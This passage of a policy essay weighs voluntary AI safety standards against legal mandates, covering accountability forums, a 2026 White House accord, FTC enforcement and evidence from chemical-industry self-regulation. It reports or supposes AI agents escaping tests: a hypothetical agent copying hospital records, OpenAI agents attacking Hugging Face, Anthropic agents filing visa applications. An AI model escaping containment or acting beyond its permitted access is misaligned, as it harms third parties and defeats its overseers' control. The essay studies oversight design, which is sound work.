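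The most worrying objection is that an elected government can misuse the power. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos model from everyone who wasn't American, according to Information Age's *Call to action Five Eyes wants AI in your security stack*. A hospital in Sydney had no vote in that decision and no obvious way to appeal it. That order and the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic give developers good reason to fear a regulator that answers to the White House.

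A well-written statute can make such abuse harder by confining the regulator to named safety risks, requiring it to give reasons and evidence, and letting a court act before the damage is done. The American order came out of an unsettled procedure that a statute could replace. But even careful laws leave some room for misuse. The EU regulation lets the Commission act in urgent cases on preliminary evidence of a violation, keeping a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. That power could prevent a disaster, but a mistaken order could ruin a small company before a court heard the case. An emergency order should therefore expire within weeks unless the regulator can justify it in full.

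These objections give legislators more guidance on how to write a mandate than reason to do without one. The objections would be stronger if developers could protect outsiders equally well by agreement, but developers have little commercial reason to adopt a standard strict enough to do that.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

A standard can also acquire legal force through government purchasing, without a new law on AI safety. Since the end of 2017 the US Defense Department has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a cybersecurity guideline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guideline doesn't bind companies in general, but the contract makes it binding on those that sign. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with federal cybersecurity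 requirements. A government could likewise buy only AI models that had passed a particular consortium's tests. Developers could refuse to take the tests, but the larger the government's share of their sales, the harder that would be.

If the law required AI developers to carry insurance, a certificate that insurers asked for could become compulsory in practice, perhaps without the legislature ever debating what it covers. Electrical testing is a precedent. Fire insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894. American workplace safety rules now require many electrical products to have approval from a recognised private laboratory, such as Underwriters Laboratories.

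Courts can give legal weight to a voluntary standard when they decide whether a company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. If Lina Khan is right that existing law already covers AI developers, someone suing a developer could cite the Frontier Model Forum's published guidance as evidence of what a careful company does, even if the developer was a start-up that had never joined the Forum.

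A company can be held liable even if it followed common practice in its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that would have kept them in harbour. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals court in New York still held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A weak safety code may therefore not protect the developers that wrote it.

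In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent multiplied by its probability. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The test would prevent an expected loss of $5 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. If the test cost $8 million, the developer would have a much better defence, even if the Forum recommended the test.

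This is a fairly legitimate way for a private standard to bind outsiders, because a public court decides in each case how much weight the standard deserves, and the start-up can argue that it was careful in some other way. The start-up would lose that chance if a legislature made the Forum's guidance the legal standard, or if it let a private verifier's certificate settle whether a developer had been careful, as the 2025 version of California's SB 813 came close to doing.

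## Who answers to whom when a commitment is broken

A judge can decide whether a developer was negligent, but usually only after somebody has been hurt and has sued. Many safety commitments are promises that no statute backs, and a developer can break one without hurting anybody. The consequences for the developer then depend on who finds out, who can demand an explanation, and what they can do if the explanation is poor.

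In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, the person or body to whom the actor owes an explanation. The actor explains and justifies its conduct, the forum asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Suppose a patient dies and the surgeon has to explain her decisions to a review panel. The panel asks why she didn't order a scan, decides that she was careless and suspends her.

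Bovens holds that accountability requires only the possibility of consequences, not their imposition, and that these can be as informal as a damaged reputation. A panel that clears a surgeon has still held her to account, provided she was under some obligation to appear. A developer that answers journalists because it wants good publicity is not accountable in this sense, since it can stop as soon as the questions become awkward.

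### Fellow members, customers, courts and the public

A developer may owe explanations to several forums at once, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Forum | What it can demand | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow members of a safety body | Whatever the members agreed to share | Criticise, withhold warnings, expel | Each member may want lenient judges for its own mistakes |
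| Customers and investors | What their contracts or securities law entitle them to know | Leave, sell their shares, sue | They mostly care about their own losses |
| Courts | Documents, and testimony under oath | Award damages, issue orders, impose fines | Somebody with the right to sue has to start a case |
| The public | Very little, unless a law requires disclosure | Protest, boycott, vote for stricter laws | It may find out late or never |

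The best forum depends partly on the purpose. Other developers will understand a technical failure at once, so they are a good audience if the aim is to stop it happening again elsewhere. But they are poorly suited to protecting the wider public, such as a hospital that has never bought an AI model. The public has the most to lose from a disaster and the weakest right to an explanation.

### The White House accord of 29 September

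The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good test of Bovens's account because its signatories designed it to show that somebody would be checking. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members are therefore outside the accord.

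The accord has four layers:

- *Controls.* The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and tries to ensure that they don't break into other systems.
- *An internal team.* Its job is to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- *An outside auditor or evaluator.* It independently assesses whether the controls work.
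- *A board committee.* Independent directors receive the reports of both the team and the auditor, and see that the company deals with what they found.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes them as writing that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They also wrote that they would carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law required it.

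The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no detailed standards for the audits. Each company chooses its own auditor. None of the four layers requires the auditor's findings to be published, and the accord originally had no deadlines.

### Following a breach through the four layers

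Suppose in March 2027 an AI agent belonging to Cedar, an imaginary signatory, escapes from a test and copies appointment records from a hospital's computers.

1. Cedar's monitoring software flags the agent's traffic, but an engineer dismisses the alert as a false alarm.
2. Two weeks later the internal team discovers the mistake and asks Cedar to stop similar tests until the monitoring works. The chief executive refuses because he wants to keep to a launch date.
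3. The outside auditor finds the alert and the refusal in Cedar's records, and reports that the monitoring is not working.
4. The board committee reads the report and questions the chief executive. He assures the directors that a repair is under way, and they let the tests continue.

So far, Cedar's chief executive has been accountable within the company. He had to explain himself to people who could question him, judge his answer and recommend his dismissal. This accountability is useful because many executives would rather fix a problem than defend it before the board.

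But the chain of accountability stops with the committee. The hospital doesn't know anything has happened, and the accord doesn't require Cedar to tell it. The auditor can't warn the hospital if the audit contract requires confidentiality. The other signatories meet Cedar to discuss standards, not to review its audit reports. State law might require Cedar to report the incident to officials, but only if it is serious enough to meet the statutory definition.

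The committee may also be weaker than the word "independent" suggests. Directors usually count as independent if they don't work for the company and have no significant business with it. At Meta, Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace directors who object to his decisions.

### What the signatories have done since

On 15 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability," according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force has 120 days to make its own recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

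Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", though the task force had no new powers. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he was considering mandatory incident reporting. He mentioned a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. Officials told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems and to keep it from happening again. The government could demand an answer because it knew about the incident and has a great deal of influence over the company, but a hospital would lack both that knowledge and that influence.

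The companies agreed to their first deadlines on 3 December, nine weeks after signing the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the details:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
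| 31 January 2027 | "[A]im to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting added "heft" to the accord. The meeting makes one kind of failure easier to see, since anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is. But the announced dates don't cover when the auditor must report or whether the public will see the result.

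### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

The Cato Institute argues that the accord may be easier to enforce than it looks, because the companies made their promises in public and the FTC, which can act against "deceptive" business practices, could punish a company that broke them. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC has to show that a company's statement, omission or action was likely to mislead customers who interpreted it reasonably, and that it was *material*, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

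The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke promises about privacy and security. In 2020 it accused Zoom of telling users that their video calls were end-to-end encrypted, so that not even Zoom could listen, when many calls were not. Zoom's claim was definite enough for the FTC to check against the software.

Most of the accord is much less definite. If Cedar promises "robust" controls and one of its agents escapes, Cedar can reply that robust controls sometimes fail. A broken promise isn't necessarily a deception either, because a company may sincerely plan to hire an auditor and then change its mind. The FTC would have a better case if the auditor left and Cedar kept telling customers that an independent auditor was checking its models.

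The December deadlines make a broken commitment a little easier to establish, since a company either hires an auditor by the date or doesn't. But the White House announced those deadlines, and the FTC would still need a statement by the company that reached its customers and mattered to them. A bank choosing a model for its payment system might well care whether an auditor had approved the controls, while somebody who uses a chatbot to plan dinners probably wouldn't.

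Even a successful case might cost Cedar little at first. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way to get refunds for customers. The FTC usually orders the company to stop and often places it under supervision for twenty years. Violating the order is much more expensive. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

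The hospital is not Cedar's customer, so Cedar never misled it. The FTC could instead call Cedar's conduct "unfair", which requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It has used this power against companies with careless data security. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" security programme, because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. An order that only told Cedar to make its controls robust could fail for the same reason.

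The FTC also decides for itself whether to bring a case. A private citizen can't sue under the FTC Act, and courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice chair of the task force working with the signatories, and the president can dismiss him at will. He might be lenient with companies that please the White House or harsh with those that don't. Cato worries about harsh treatment, because the accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a signatory that falls short.

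Cato is right that the FTC could act, but a company that has made precise claims to its customers faces a much greater threat than one that signed nothing or promised only to take safety seriously. Legislators could make vagueness less advantageous by requiring every developer to make the same specific statements about its auditor and its controls.

### Suits by shareholders and injured parties

Shareholders can sue if a company misled them and they lost money when the truth came out. They face much the same problem as the FTC, because American courts tend to treat general statements about high standards as aspirations that no investor would rely on. Shareholders must also prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

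The accord's board committee could also make it easier for shareholders to sue the directors. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder's case go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after three people died from eating its contaminated ice cream. The board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. Cedar's directors would have a committee, but they would also have a written warning from the auditor, which shareholders could use as evidence if the directors knowingly ignored it.

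Any damages in such a case normally go to the company, because the directors have wronged the company rather than the victims. The hospital would have to bring its own claim for negligence. It would need to discover that Cedar's agent had copied the records and show that Cedar's carelessness had caused it a loss. The auditor's report might be its best evidence. Cato expects audits to help courts distinguish recklessness from honest accidents, which is plausible as long as courts can see the audits. But a company might have its lawyers commission the audit and then claim that the report is confidential legal advice.

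The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a developer's policy blueprint, argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to the developer's other obligations. It adds that somebody still has to turn this principle into a workable legal standard. Liability is also of limited use for near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss.

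People who were not misled themselves have occasionally challenged a company's public claims. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that the constitution protected its speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court decided that the statements could count as advertising because they were meant to help sell shoes. Nike settled the next year. In 2004, voters changed the law to require private plaintiffs to have lost money themselves, which would prevent most campaigners from suing an AI developer for breaking a pledge.

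### Expulsion, leaks and publicity

The members of a consortium could expel a company that broke its promises. Expulsion hurts most when customers care about membership. In 2016 the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil suspended the certification of IOI, a large Malaysian producer, after an environmental group complained about its plantations in Indonesia. Unilever, Mars and other big buyers moved to cut ties with IOI, which agreed to improvements and regained its certification within months.

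AI has few of these links so far. The accord has no procedure for complaints or expulsion, and most customers don't choose a model because its developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum could take away a developer's vote and its right to advertise its membership, rather than expel it, and keep sending it urgent warnings so that its customers don't suffer for the breach.

When a company's internal checks fail, outsiders may learn of it only from an employee. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive apologised, and within days the company began releasing former employees from these promises. The journalists had no legal power over OpenAI, but they had documents, and their story could make it harder for the company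 to recruit.

Relying on employees to go to the press is an unreliable way to enforce a safety commitment. It requires an employee who understands the problem and is willing to risk her career, and it works best on problems that make a good story. A faulty monitoring system may be much more dangerous than a harsh contract but much harder to explain. Legal protection for employees helps, especially if they can take their evidence to an official first instead of having to choose between staying silent and going to a newspaper.

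### When a public regulator doesn't act

A regulator with legal powers could force Cedar to explain itself, and would also have to answer to others. Cedar could challenge the regulator's decision in court, legislators could question its head and cut its budget, and citizens could vote for legislators who promised to change it. None of this guarantees that the regulator will act. A Trump administration order gave the FTC until 11 March 2026 to explain how consumer protection law applies to AI models. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that more than a month later the FTC had not published the guidance, and the Commerce Department had missed two other deadlines.

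A company can usually get a court to review a penalty, but a victim will find it much harder to get a review of a regulator's failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sued to make the Food and Drug Administration act over drugs used for executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should generally leave such decisions to the agency. A legislature can change this by imposing a specific duty, such as requiring the regulator to investigate every escape of an AI agent within 30 days.

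Even so, the public has a better chance of learning about a regulator's failure than about a board committee's. Between 1992 and 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantial complaints about the investment manager Bernard Madoff but never uncovered his fraud. The commission's inspector general then investigated and published a report on what its staff had missed, and Congress questioned its officials in public. If Cedar's directors ignored an auditor's warning, nobody would be required to publish a comparable report.

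### Confidential reports and public ones

If developers had to publish every report of a breach, people would report fewer of their own mistakes. Suppose Cedar's engineers make 100 mistakes a year that could have caused serious harm. If Cedar has to publish each report, the engineers report 30, and public pressure gets Cedar to fix 27 of them. If the reports are confidential, the engineers report 80, but Cedar can ignore them more easily. The confidential system then prevents more accidents only if Cedar fixes more than 27 of the 80, or about a third. Outsiders can't see whether it does.

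American aviation gets honest reports without leaving airlines and pilots to judge themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so in 1976 it had NASA take over collecting confidential safety reports. NASA removes the names and publishes what pilots can learn from the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

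The Super Intelligence Force has not separated the job of learning from companies from the job of investigating them. Clayton wants dialogue with companies to be "candid and comprehensive", but he also wants to act as a policeman, and one of his vice chairs is investigating AI companies. A developer's lawyers would be unwise to let its engineers speak freely in those meetings. A separate office could receive reports of near misses and share the technical lessons, while the FTC investigated deliberate or concealed breaches using evidence it gathered itself.

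The need for candour doesn't justify keeping the rules secret. The White House finished its framework for voluntary model reviews in the summer but would not say whether it would release the text, even though publishing it would not have exposed anyone's mistakes. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies the White House had not briefed could have trouble deciding whether to take part.

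It also doesn't justify hiding an incident from the people it affects. Cedar should tell the hospital about the copied records at once, so the hospital can warn its patients and check its systems. The technical details can wait until Cedar has closed the gap that let the agent out. Security researchers already work roughly this way. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

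The accord's signatories could publish a good deal without discouraging anyone from reporting mistakes. Each could name its auditor, disclose what else it pays that auditor for, and release the auditor's overall conclusion and the number of serious problems still unfixed after 90 days. If that number rose from two to nine in a year, a customer or legislator would know to ask why without seeing any confidential reports.

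## Whether members keep their commitments and whether risk falls

An auditor can confirm that a developer did what it promised, but the promise may not have made anyone safer. Suppose a hospital's managers pledge to improve hygiene, and a year later 95% of the staff wash their hands before touching a patient, up from 60%. The hospital has kept its promise, but if most infections came from a contaminated water tank, patients will fall ill about as often as before.

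Signing a pledge, keeping it and reducing harm need to be measured separately. A developer that pledges to test its models for help with biological weapons might run no tests, run tests that miss the danger, or find the danger and release the model anyway. Even if it tested well and acted on the results, attackers might switch to a competitor's model. Studies of AI developers so far mostly count signatures and kept promises, so the best evidence about harm comes from other industries.

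### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find flaws, sharing information about dangers, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-made images and sound.

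Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

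The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen earned nothing. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits the rest of the paper, because the other five companies earned at most two of three points each, which makes at most 10 of the 48 points available to all sixteen, or 20.8%.

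A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may protect its weights well but say little about how, because the details would help a thief.

Some of the high scores overstate what the companies did. Half the companies were counted as meeting the commitment on labelling AI-made images and sound because they didn't make models that produce either. All sixteen earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only seven could show that they belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, and only two could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting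 images of child abuse on its platforms.

The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do this kind of testing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment within about six months, partly so that the public can tell whether the commitments changed anything.

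### The Seoul commitments and the newest grades

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, include a promise that is much easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

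The other companies had kept that promise, though many were slow to do so. More than half of the frameworks counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had appeared only that year.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risk. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. But they also found many of the commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. Like Wang's team, they assessed what companies had written, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest.

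The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the most recent scores. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of AI that is more capable than people, was a D+.

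The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The changes also make compliance scores harder to interpret, because a company that drops a pledge can keep its word more easily without making anyone safer. This happened when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge in February.

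The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish or answer. Mistral came last although it had signed the European Union's entire code, and the reviewers' first recommendation was that it publish a full safety framework.

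OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, on evidence up to 3 June. In July, its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers were comparing companies' practices and gave OpenAI only a C+ for risk assessment, so the attack doesn't show that they were wrong. But a customer who used the ranking to predict which company was least likely to cause an accident would have been misled.

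### Who joins, and why it distorts the comparison

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% in Wang's scoring, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum's published guidance on how to carry out such commitments may have helped, but its members might have scored just as well without joining. The Forum admits only companies that can already show a safety record, and most of its members are very large, with plenty of staff to document what they do.

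When members differ from non-members for reasons unrelated to membership, this *selection effect* can make a programme look better or worse than it is. Suppose five careful developers each release models with 2 dangerous flaws a year, and five careless developers each release models with 8. Five of the ten then join a safety body that does nothing.

| Who joins | Flaws per member | Flaws per non-member | What the body appears to do |
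|---|---|---|---|
| 4 careful, 1 careless | 3.2 | 6.8 | Cut flaws by more than half |
| 1 careful, 4 careless | 6.8 | 3.2 | More than double them |

Careful companies may join because they already meet the conditions and want customers to know it, while careless ones may join so that after an accident they can say they were following the industry's accepted practice.

Now suppose the careless companies join and the body does cut each member's flaws by a quarter. The members' average falls from 6.8 to 5.1, which is still much worse than the average of 3.2 among companies outside. A researcher who looked only at the latest year would conclude that the body was useless or harmful.

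She would do better to compare each company with its own past, which would show the fall from 6.8 to 5.1. But that can also mislead her if a company joined just after hiring a new head of safety who would have reduced the flaws anyway. The best solution is to assign the treatment by lottery, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. A lottery can't decide which companies join a voluntary programme, so researchers have to rely on statistical substitutes.

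### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The association told companies to reduce pollution but let them set their own targets and assess their own progress. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

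*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the US government's inventory of toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The study gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and judged each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business.

The companies that joined were already dirtier than their competitors, as in the second row of the table. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about the slower improvement because it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more accurately.

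The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. That total alone doesn't show that Responsible Care succeeded. The programme may have contributed to the improvement at companies that hadn't joined, perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to them. But it would be hard to defend the programme by arguing that it had more effect on those companies than on its members.

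Responsible Care does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. A safety body can therefore gain acceptance even when its members' performance doesn't improve, so its popularity is poor evidence that it is working.

The programme looks better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Companies that join may already differ in safety from those that don't, so they used the fact that some companies had joined because regulators were pressing them about pollution. If that pressure affected accidents only by making companies join,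 membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

That assumption may be too generous, because a company under pressure about pollution might also replace its leaking pipes and so have fewer accidents whether or not it joined. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members with similar non-members, the benefit shrank to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, still worth about $180 million a year by their estimate. But the benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that only early members benefited, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

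Self-interest could explain why the programme did more about accidents than about pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. AI developers similarly have more incentive to prevent harm to themselves than harm to others.

### What outside certification added

Responsible Care also required the chemical companies to make their safety and environmental policies public, but when a campaign group telephoned members' plants in 1998, only a quarter were willing and able to provide the information. By then the association had introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, but these were not audits and didn't identify violations.

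From 2005, every member had to have an outside body certify its management practices and had to renew the certificate every three years. Critics had asked for something like this for years, but it seems to have made very little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, but neither emissions nor accidents showed signs of a large one.

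One possible reason is that the certifiers checked management practices rather than results. A plant can have an excellent procedure for reducing waste and still pollute as much as before. The Gujarat auditors measured pollution, and a regulator could close a plant based on their findings. AI auditors who confirm only that a developer has a monitoring team and a board committee would, like the certifiers, be checking management practices.

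Certification has a better record in environmental management. Several studies that Li and colleagues review found that companies polluted less after outsiders certified them under ISO 14001, an international standard. But those companies chose to seek certification, so selection may explain part of the difference.

The threat of expulsion might also help by discouraging companies that would join only to look responsible. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade associations' programmes and concluded that those without a real threat of expulsion were more likely to attract dirty companies. With only four programmes, the effect of expulsion is difficult to separate from other differences between the industries. Nash has also pointed out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in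 industries that the public already distrusted, so even whether an industry has a code depends partly on that distrust.

### Inspections by lottery in California

Unusually good evidence on compulsion comes from California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected.

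After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% on average, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers detected no loss of sales or jobs at the inspected companies, and no increase in their likelihood of closing.

The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as only "moderate". The inspection agency had chosen workplaces by lot, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they had to find comparable workplaces themselves. This could have introduced selection bias, though a large bias is less likely because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

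A later study by the same three economists, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), supports the result. They examined a federal programme that targets workplaces where people are injured two to four times as often as the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Some of the inspectors visited eligible workplaces chosen at random. The economists reported that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 9% over the next five years.

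Both groups in the Californian study had to obey the same safety laws, and the only intended difference between them was the inspection. The study therefore shows that inspections add to the effect of a law companies already have to follow. It doesn't show how much the law achieves by itself, or that a mandate works better than a voluntary programme. For AI, the study supports funding inspectors more strongly than it supports passing another law.

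### When compulsory oversight failed

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and started one of the largest oil spills in history. A federal agency, the Minerals Management Service, issued offshore drilling permits, wrote compulsory safety rules and sent inspectors. But it also collected the government's income from oil, which gave it a reason to keep companies drilling.

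The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in 2011 that the agency had lacked the money and expertise to keep up with the industry. The agency's regulations did not require the pressure test that could have warned the crew that oil and gas were leaking into the well. The crew ran the test anyway but misread the result. Neither the agency nor the industry had a standard procedure for interpreting it, so even perfect enforcement of the regulations would not have corrected the crew's mistake.

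The commission wanted a stronger and more independent public regulator. It also recommended that the oil industry create a safety body modelled on INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, whose inspectors knew the technology well. It did not think either could replace the other.

### Features of programmes that work

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who carried out the first Responsible Care study with Lenox, draws on later research. He writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law. He adds that they check compliance impartially, often through outsiders, and give members somewhere to negotiate new rules. The table compares the main features that the studies support with what AI developers had by early December 2026.

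| Feature | Evidence for it | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for poor performance | Responsible Care had none at first, and its members improved no faster than others; INPO had a public regulator behind it | The Frontier Model Forum can't fine anyone; the EU and California can |
| Outsiders who measure results | Auditors in Gujarat measured pollution, which fell; certifiers in the chemical industry checked practices, with no clear effect | METR and public institutes test some models, mostly by invitation |
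| Entry conditions and expulsion | Dirtier companies joined Responsible Care | The Forum has entry conditions; the White House accord has no procedure for expulsion |
| Precise promises | Wang and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues found many promises too vague to check | The accord sets dates for hiring auditors but no detailed standard for their work |

The evidence is weaker for precise promises than for the other features. A precise promise is easier to check, but no study in the table shows that it prevents more harm than a vague one. A company could promise something precise but useless, such as a 40-page report every quarter.

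None of these researchers changed one feature while keeping the rest the same. INPO had several advantages at once, and nobody can say how well it would have worked without one of them. It is reasonable to think that outside checks and penalties need each other, since auditors can't enforce their findings without penalties, and regulators need reliable measurements to know whom to punish.

### Rare disasters

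Researchers could measure a 9.5% fall in injuries because people get hurt at work every day. A disaster caused by an AI model might happen once in decades or never. King and Lenox faced the same problem with chemical accidents. They considered accidents too rare to reveal much about one company, so they measured emissions instead.

Suppose that each of six developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that a safety body halves this to 1%. That would be a major achievement, but the chance of a year without any disaster would rise only from about 89% (0.98^6) to about 94% (0.99^6). Over ten years, the chance of no disaster would be about 30% without the body and 55% with it. Halving the risk would therefore make a decade without disaster less than twice as likely, and the developers' models would have changed greatly by then.

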